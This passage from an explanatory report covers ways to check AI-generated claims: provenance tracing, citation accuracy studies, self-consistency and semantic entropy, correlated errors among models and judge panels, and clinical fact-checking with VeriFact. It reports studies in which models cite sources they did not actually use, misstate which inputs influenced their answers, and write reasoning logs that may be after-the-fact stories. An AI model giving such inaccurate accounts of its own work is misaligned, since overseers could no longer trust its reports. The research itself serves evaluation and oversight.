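A complete trace can still lead to a source that is wrong for the purpose. Cheney and colleagues open their survey with a case from September 2008, when Google News promoted an undated article about the near-bankruptcy of United Airlines. The events dated from 2002, but investors took them for current news and the airline's share price plunged. The article was genuine and anyone could follow the link to it, but readers didn't have its date. A link can also lead to the wrong document, as when a model doing bookkeeping attaches the wrong invoice to an entry.

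Other traces have missing steps. Suppose a clerk downloads the refund table, corrects three amounts by hand in a spreadsheet and uploads the result. The lineage system records the upload as a new dataset with no ancestors and doesn't record the corrections. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found a similar gap in software that carries out scientific research. Of 24 systems, 83% had published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

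A trace can also be too coarse. Many lineage systems record which tables a job read, but not which rows. If the trace for a refund message leads to a table of 40,000 refunds, the clerk still has to find the right one, and can't tell whether the model read that row or a different one. Recording provenance for every row avoids this but adds overhead, which Gatterbauer's course material puts at about 30% for ORCHESTRA, a research system for sharing data. An organisation may reasonably accept that overhead for payments and use a coarser trace for marketing statistics.

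### How often a cited source supports the sentence

A language model's citations are traces too. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, and the model writes an answer that cites them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may recall "Berlin" from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful.

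Several recent studies have measured correctness on the web. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tests research agents, programs in which a model searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC gave 14 models research questions from that benchmark and another. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

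Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, ran the largest of these tests. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities and downloaded the cited pages where they could. They scored 761,495 citations on a five-level scale and counted the two lowest levels as failures. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers biomedical research questions, and two language models judged whether each cited paper supported the claim next to it.

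| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Citations that support the claim | 78% to 94% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations that support the facts, for leading commercial models | 39% to 77% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations that misrepresent the source | 12% to 45%, 31% overall |
| OpenBioRQ, first judge | Existing papers that don't support the claim | 13% to 57% |
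| OpenBioRQ, second judge | Same citations | 8% to 65% |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the first range, from OpenAI's research agent to Claude with search. Newer models have since replaced those in the table.

In Onweller and colleagues' test, at least 94% of the leading models' links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. A reader who only clicks a citation to see whether it looks right will rarely notice a problem, even when the page doesn't support the claim. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links worked and pages were on topic almost as often as before.

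As with Vectara's summaries, longer answers have more chances to contain an error. In Seo and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in 13% of citations, but it averaged almost 13 citations per answer, so 63% of its answers contained at least one such error. Published figures differ partly because some count whole answers and others count individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked that support.

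The figures also depend heavily on the checker. The two judges in *OpenBioRQ* read only titles and abstracts, and for the same 1,210 citations one put a model's failure rate at 20% and the other at 13%. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a checker that reads only the start of a source overstates the rate of unsupported citations severalfold. The paper's own checker did worse on realistic errors than on artificial ones. A cut-off that caught 90% of artificial mismatches caught only 37% of the claims that people had labelled unsupported.

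When a passage has one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every uncited sentence before it. This probably lowers their scores, because a writer who meant to support only the last sentence gets several failures. Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the distinct pages, and a page may have changed or looked different to the model's search tool. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because the sites that blocked them were mostly forums. That is a good argument about how suitable the sources were, but it doesn't show that the models misrepresented forums more often than other pages.

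An audit can report a problem that its own errors created. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to nothing. After a reader questioned the figures, a recheck of the data and software showed that the result did not hold. Together, the studies support the conclusion that unsupported citations are common on the web, but they do not establish a single rate. An organisation that wants a rate for its own records has to measure it on those records and have people check a sample of the checker's verdicts.

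### Whether the model used the source it cites

Reading a source can't show whether the model used it, so researchers alter the sources and see whether the citations change. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to write cited answers. They copied a few words from an answer into a passage the model had not cited for those words, then asked the question again. When the model repeated its statement, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% if it was random.

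Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. Across three sets of questions that used Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13%. On a fourth set, which used other web pages, it moved for 3% of claims.

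Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier test lacked. In one version of the experiment, they added words to passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, and the model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words the rate was 100%, because the researchers had picked passages that the model already cited. The high rate with the added words therefore doesn't show that those words caused the citations. The researchers also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers, and none of them cited more faithfully than the model it came from.

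Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven is unfaithful, which is more than the test can show. The test measures how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but ordinary passages don't contain words planted from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the passage does contain the words once they are planted, so a model that cites it may be following its instruction to answer from the passages.

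Some evidence from a model's internal workings suggests that word matches between a question and a document affect whether the model cites the document. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal values between the two runs to see which ones changed whether it cited. If the question was about the capital of Uganda, the presence of "Uganda" in the document had a large effect. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that whether the model cites is determined partly separately from what it answers, although they studied one small model and did not trace how it produced its answers.

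A more direct test is to remove the source. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) call a piece of information influential if the model gives the answer it points to when the information is present, but at most once in four tries when it is removed. They asked eleven leading models to name any information they had relied on. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported relying on the suggestion in 65% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

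Those figures concern suggestions from users, and models may treat documents differently. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests with passages, a small untrained model often credited a passage that had not mattered. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential passages, was 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5. Training it on the results of removal tests raised this to between 0.77 and 0.84. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which of several documents would change its decision most if removed. The model picked the right one on 26% of 200 questions.

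For a single refund message, correctness matters more than faithfulness. If the ledger contains a refund of €120 for the right order, the customer doesn't care how the model arrived at the number. Faithfulness matters once the records change. Suppose the model learned in training that the shop accepts returns for 30 days. It cites the current returns policy, which also allows 30 days, so every check passes. If the shop then cuts the period to 14 days, the model may keep promising 30 days and citing the same policy. The shop can test for this in advance by changing the period in a copy of the policy and seeing whether the answer changes.

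### Recording what AI agents do with data

The problem grows when a model works as an agent in the AI sense, meaning a program that carries out a task by calling other software step by step. A refund figure may pass through a search, a database query, a calculation and a summary within a few seconds. PROV-AGENT extends the W3C vocabulary to these workflows, and commercial monitoring tools record each call with its inputs and outputs. If those records are complete, a clerk can trace a figure back to the query that returned it.

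Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, argue in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) that a log of calls is not enough to understand why an agent reached its conclusion. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks whether one component is responding. It might be working through every layer in turn, or it might have seen a telltale code in the error message. The log would look the same either way. Their record therefore adds fields for the reason behind each step, the conclusion drawn from it and the evidence for the final verdict.

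The agent fills in those fields itself, so they may contain a plausible story written afterwards, as Vispute and Kadam admit. An independent log of the agent's calls can be used to check its account of what it did, but not its stated reasons. For tracing a figure, the calls and the data they returned are the more useful part of the record.

Provenance can also stop a bad message before it goes out. *Data Flow Control* proposes using provenance polynomials to write rules about which data may flow where. The shop could have a rule that no message to Ana may depend on another customer's rows. The polynomial ax + by would pass, and one that contained c or z would not. This rule would prevent mix-ups between customers, but it would not stop a message that used the wrong one of Ana's two refunds.

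### Locating an error and suspecting one

Lineage is most useful once somebody knows that a figure is wrong. In a chain of 16 steps, a clerk who can check the data after each step starts in the middle. If the data is already wrong there, the error came from that step or an earlier one; otherwise it came later. Repeating this on the remaining steps finds the faulty one in four checks, provided that only one step introduced the error and no later step hid it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) applies a related idea to research systems in which several AI agents pass work to each other. It checks a sample of sentences from every agent and calculates an error rate for each agent, so that a developer knows which one to fix.

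But lineage does not by itself show that a figure is wrong. In the shop's May report, every job ran without a fault and read the table it was supposed to read, and the chain looked the same as it had in months when the exchange rate was right. Only the reconciliation with the bank revealed that €600 was unaccounted for. Lineage then narrowed the search from all the shop's systems to one table.

Lineage can also show whether two accounts are independent enough to be worth reconciling. A dashboard that used the same table of refunds in euros as the May report would have matched the report's €19,000, but tracing both figures back would have revealed the shared table. Lineage reveals only the shared sources that somebody recorded. If it begins at the ledger, it won't show that the ledger and the model's message both relied on a mistyped returns form.

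## Experiments on self-consistency: when a model agrees with its own errors

Some claims in the shop's messages have no record behind them. For example, no ledger contains instructions for getting salt stains out of suede. The shop can still measure the model's self-consistency, which is how well its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. This takes only computing time. The answers can differ because the program picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely word.

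### From voting to semantic entropy

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used agreement between a model's answers to improve accuracy. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many solutions (40 in their main experiments), and kept the most common final answer. They expected correct solutions to reach the same answer by different reasoning, and incorrect ones to be spread across many answers. On a set of school maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Those models are long obsolete, but the method is still widely used.

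A vote needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Later methods work on free text and use disagreement as a warning. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, describe two of them. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, samples several responses and measures how well they agree, for instance by comparing their wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, compares meanings instead. A second, smaller language model decides whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, the program puts them in the same cluster. With p for the share of answers in each cluster, the entropy is

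H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return her shoes, and the model, sampled five times, answers "30 days", "You have thirty days", "It's 30 days", "14 days" and "60 days". The first three answers form one cluster with p = 0.6, and the other two each form their own cluster with p = 0.2.

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37

| Five answers | H |
|---|---|
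| Five different periods | 2.32 |
| 30 days three times, 14 days once, 60 days once | 1.37 |
| 30 days five times | 0 |

The shop would choose a cut-off and flag any answer with a higher entropy. But if it has just shortened its return period to 14 days, the last row contains five wrong answers and has the lowest possible entropy.

### Contradictions in answers that nobody can grade

Related questions can reveal errors that repeating one question doesn't. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using them to test models whose answers people cannot grade, either because the model is better than any human or because the truth isn't known yet. The tester looks for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give the team at least a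 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

One experiment tested the self-consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and transformed versions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

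GPT-4 contradicted itself much more often when it forecast events. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points on 11% of question pairs. Fluri and colleagues then told it to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Failures on this test fell to 3%, but failures between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17%. GPT-4 is old, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current models. The side effect is still a reason not to assume that training a model to pass one consistency test makes it consistent in general.

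Fluri and colleagues stress that finding no contradictions doesn't show that a model is right. Like a trial balance, a consistency check can't detect errors that agree with each other. A model that treats every return period as 30 days will give consistent but wrong answers about deadlines, reminders and late returns.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

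They first counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. As a result, a greater share of the larger models' errors were ones that sampling cannot reveal. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to the much stronger models now in use.

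Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral. For each model, they built one test set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all the errors were inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

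| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from 10 samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal values | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal values | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

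The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. If a model has just given the same wrong answer 15 times, ten more samples at the same temperature will nearly always agree, so the entropy will be close to zero. Some correct answers vary more than that, so AUROC can fall below 0.5. The fourth row is more informative because the classifier doesn't use samples. The classifier's performance also dropped, which suggests that self-consistent errors look more like correct answers inside the model too.

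Such errors are more common with some models and questions than with others. Li and colleagues put questions about Wikipedia passages to LLaMA3-8B, another 2024 model, ten times each. For about 12% of its wrong answers, all ten outputs were identical. The share for which all ten had the same meaning must be at least that high, since outputs can express the same error in different words. Li and colleagues then trained the model on many wordings of each correct answer, hoping that its guesses would vary more. This modestly raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on those questions, from 0.705 to as much as 0.759.

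On harder questions, repeated errors can be much more common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science and gives four options per question. On this set, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed in 77% of the results for gpt-4.1. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results and 52% of all results, so a user could learn almost nothing from high agreement about whether an answer was right. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time.

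Part of that agreement seems to have come from favouring certain positions in the list of options rather than from the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and the participants didn't record which exact versions they used. In a smaller rerun with recorded versions, gpt-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did but was no more accurate.

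Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this reasoning using Qwen3, which can run with it on or off. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. If a model gives five wrong answers, three "12" and two "15", 4 of the 10 pairs match, a rate of 40%. The table gives the average rates for the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, in that order.

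| Problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open answers | 38%, 30% | 51%, 49% |
| AIME, whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 14%, 10% | 26%, 19% |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 65%, 61% | 77%, 74% |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 60%, 59% | 75%, 77% |

The rate also rose on a fifth set and in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The nine comparisons matter because reasoning removes many of the easier errors, which could have changed the average by itself. Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will therefore get fewer errors, but asking again is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

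In a medical case study from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for scores on standard tests. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it worse.

### Why the model's own probabilities are not enough

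Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, offers a mathematical reason why detectors that use only a model's own output miss some errors. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next word a probability p_M, and a better-informed reference gives it a probability p_O. Chakrabarti defines the gap for each word as

δ = log p_M − log p_O

Averaging over the words that the model might choose, the squared gap splits into two parts:

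mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The mean of δ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It equals the cross-entropy between the two distributions minus the model's entropy. Of these quantities, only the model's entropy can be calculated without the reference.

Suppose the model gives "30 days" a probability of 90% and "14 days" a probability of 10%.

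| Reference's probabilities | Model's entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days 90%, 14 days 10% | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| 30 days 10%, 14 days 90% | 0.47 bits | 2.54 bits |

The model's probabilities are the same in both rows, so no calculation on them can distinguish a model that matches the reference from one that is far from it. Entropy is still useful because uncertain models are often wrong. Chakrabarti found that entropy and the gap rose together at the first unsupported claim in a text. Entropy then fell back within about one word, while the gap lasted several words longer.

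Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models write long factual answers and used a Claude model with web search to check each claim. In runs of consecutive unsupported claims, the later claims had about 30% lower semantic entropy than the first. The later claims were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones (10,900 against 2,858). After inventing one fact, the models showed fewer signs of uncertainty when inventing others. The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how many a detector would miss at a given false alarm rate.

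Chakrabarti concludes that a detector without access to the model's internals needs an external reference that takes few resources to use. A trusted record is one, and a second model might be another.

### Asking a second model

Two models can both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens from the share of false claims that each model accepts, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

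false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%, which is five times as many but still half of what the better model would accept alone.

Different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different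 companies and had different designs. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but if this pattern continues, replacing a pair of models with more accurate ones will make their remaining errors more alike.

Ding found shared errors between newer models from different companies, though in a small sample. On 14 of the 46 GPQA questions compared, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model chose each option, chance would have produced about five matches. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, gpt-4.1 shared the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions both got wrong, too few to rule out chance. The test itself may have caused some of the shared errors, because a few of its questions appear to be ambiguous or to have a wrong official answer.

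Organisations also use panels of models as judges, for example to decide which of two answers is better. If K judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers. For six judges, the formula gives 1.9 votes, close to the paper's own estimate of 1.88. Adding five open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, raised the estimate to 3.83 because the two groups shared fewer errors with each other. The added judges were less accurate, however, so the larger panel's verdicts were not necessarily better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two votes and did not meaningfully beat the best one. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models, the best panel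 of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

In Gorbett and colleagues' study of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. The study used classifiers that read each model's internal values to determine whether the model accepted a claim. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families. Family made little difference because about half of false agreement came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends only on accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a better guide than family when choosing a second model.

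Gorbett and colleagues also adapted the contradiction test to pairs of models. They showed both models a statement and, separately, its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and the tester can be sure of this without knowing any arithmetic. On three of the data sets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test missed the other shared errors, mostly because at least one model had accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which is not a contradiction.

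*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests a vote on material closer to office work. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions without internet access. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

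Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%. A law firm that doesn't know which model is best would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively "know" the answer. Fifteen models guessing independently among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is no evidence of such knowledge. The gap between the vote and the best model is better evidence that the weaker models' shared errors outvoted correct answers.

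### Two ways of counting shared errors

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models, which seems to contradict the findings above. They found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

The two kinds of study start from different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong and count how often the wrong answers match. Tan and colleagues start with all the questions on which the first model repeated an error, including those that the second got right. They count an overlap only when the second model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. In an invented example, suppose the second model is wrong on 40% of these questions, gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeats it every time in 40% of those.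 The overlap is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%, even though the match rate among shared failures is 60%.

| Study | Starting point | What counts as a match | Result | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | First model repeats an error | Second model repeats it too | 9.6% | Free text |
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | 60% | Four options |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | 42% | Mostly ten options |
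| Ding, gpt-4.1 and three Claude models | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | 50% to 71% | Four options |

Question format also affects how often wrong answers match, because a four-option question has only three wrong options, while a free-text question allows any number of mistakes. In Althoubi's comparisons within a single model, with reasoning off, wrong answers matched 10% to 14% of the time on AIME, where the answer is a whole number below 1,000, and 61% to 65% of the time on four-option questions. Those question sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so format may not account for the whole difference. Tan and colleagues' figure comes from a single pair of models, the second of which was much larger and probably got many of the questions right.

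For the ledger's Bayes calculation, the shop needs the chance that a second model confirms a wrong claim. Neither study measures this directly. The 60% is too high because it leaves out cases in which the second model is right and would object. The 9.6% is probably too low for a check that asks the second model only once, because it leaves out errors that the model makes in some samples but not others. Both studies also had each model answer on its own, and a second model that sees the first one's fluent answer may be more inclined to accept it.

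### Using self-consistency where no record exists

Repeated sampling is still good at finding errors that vary between samples. Even with reasoning on, agreement among Qwen3's eight answers distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500, and 0.81 to 0.83 across Althoubi's other four problem sets. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and all five sets, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote.

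Agreement is least useful on hard multiple-choice questions, where some right answers are lucky guesses that no detector can tell from knowledge. Althoubi estimates that 53% of the right answers that Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, gave on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses. Agreement is more useful on open questions with many possible wrong answers, provided the model's guesses vary.

Sampling can also show where more effort is worthwhile. In a simulation on the collected answers, Ding stopped sampling each question once its answers had reached a consensus. This used 60% fewer samples than asking every question 50 times, with the same error rate. A shop could save staff time in a similar way by having a clerk check only the answers that vary and a random sample of the unanimous ones. The random sample is necessary because the shop can't tell from the answers alone how many of the unanimous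 ones are wrong.

If the shop has a few thousand answers that people have already marked right or wrong, it can also train a classifier on the internal values of two open-weight models, as Tan and colleagues did. The second model only reads the first model's answer, without voting or writing its own. Adding it improved the detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested. However, somebody must first have checked the marked answers against something more reliable than the model.

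## Experiments on checking written claims against records

Patient records are good for testing these checks because hospitals write a great deal about each patient, and doctors can judge whether the records support a statement. Much of the research uses MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

### Checking a hospital summary against the patient's notes

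When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that includes a short account of the stay. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks such accounts against the patient's other notes. A language model first splits the account into short statements, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". It splits the other notes into facts in the same way, and a program stores these in a searchable database. For each statement, the program finds the facts that are closest in meaning and wording, and a smaller model ranks them by relevance. The language model then reads the statement alongside up to 50 of these facts, with the date and type of the note each came from, and gives a verdict and a reason.

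The verdict can be "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" covers statements that the record contradicts and statements that it supports only in part.

Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III and used two accounts of each patient's stay. A doctor had written one at the time, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote the other from the notes. The same model also split the accounts into statements and judged them. Every account was split twice, once into whole sentences and once into single claims, which produced 13,290 statements. (*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the data set that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues released to match the paper's final version in *NEJM AI*, has 13,070.) Three clinicians also judged each statement, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer. Further doctors settled the cases in which all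 three differed. The 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this, about two and a half minutes per judgement.

The table shows how often the clinicians agreed with each other and how often VeriFact, at its best settings, agreed with the final verdict. The last column treats "not supported" and "not addressed" as one verdict.

| Statements | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact, three verdicts | VeriFact, two verdicts |
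|---|---|---|---|
| Model's account, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Model's account, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Doctor's account, single claims | 73.3% | 65% | 79.2% |
| Doctor's account, sentences | 66.6% | 67% | 78.5% |

Chung and colleagues take the 92.7% to suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison is uneven because it compares VeriFact's agreement with a majority verdict to one clinician's agreement with another, and both of those clinicians make mistakes. If two clinicians each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 94% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree only 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of the time. By this rough calculation, individual clinicians would beat VeriFact on the single claims in the model's accounts and roughly match it on the sentences. VeriFact's figures also come from the best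 of 72 combinations of settings, picked using the same statements it was scored on.

### How often a check catches an unsupported statement

Most statements in accounts that a model wrote from the notes are supported, so overall agreement depends mostly on those statements. In one account that Chung and colleagues show in full, VeriFact judged 27 of 30 statements supported. A program that always answered "supported" would have matched 90% of those verdicts without flagging any of the other three statements.

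VeriFact recognises supported statements well, but it often labels statements "not supported" where clinicians label them "not addressed". In the same account, it found no mention of vomiting or cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, in the notes it had retrieved, yet it labelled the vomiting statement "not addressed" and the cardiomyopathy statement "not supported". The difference matters to a doctor because a contradiction calls for a correction, while a statement that the record doesn't address may be invented or may be new information.

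The most confident flags from a different checker, tested on the same data, detected few of the unsupported statements. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), about 8% of the statements used for development were "not supported". The flags caught 18% of the unsupported statements (sensitivity), and 29% of the flags were correct (precision). Out of 1,000 statements, the checker would therefore flag about 50, of which about 14 would be unsupported, and miss about 66 other unsupported statements.

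The clinicians also had trouble with these statements. When at least one of the three chose "not supported", they agreed with each other only 31% to 34% of the time. After correction for chance, their agreement was close to zero (0.00 to 0.09).

Part of this low agreement comes from how the researchers selected the statements, since a single dissenting vote was enough to include one. When two clinicians agree and the third doesn't, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. The measured agreement is about that level, so a different trio of clinicians might often have reached a different majority. This limits how well any checker can score on these statements and makes a measured sensitivity less certain than its decimal places make it look. There is much less room to disagree about a refund amount than about why a doctor put a patient on a ventilator, which was the subject of one of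 the statements VeriFact rejected.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

The number of facts the judging model received mattered more than any other setting. With 5 facts per statement, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 71% of single claims from model-written accounts. With 50 facts, agreement rose to 89%, and Chung and colleagues saw no sign that it had levelled off. Agreement fell to 84% when the search covered only the current hospital stay. A correct statement looks unsupported when the search misses the note that confirms it, so many apparent errors in the text can be failures of the search.

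The order in which evidence is listed can change the verdict. One statement claimed that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but doctors had attributed the confusion to an infection. When the program listed the facts by relevance, the model answered "not supported" and cited the infection. When the program listed the same facts chronologically, the model answered "supported" and cited the nurse's note, which only established that he had taken the pill. The order made little difference across all statements, but this example shows how a model can wrongly infer that one event caused another.

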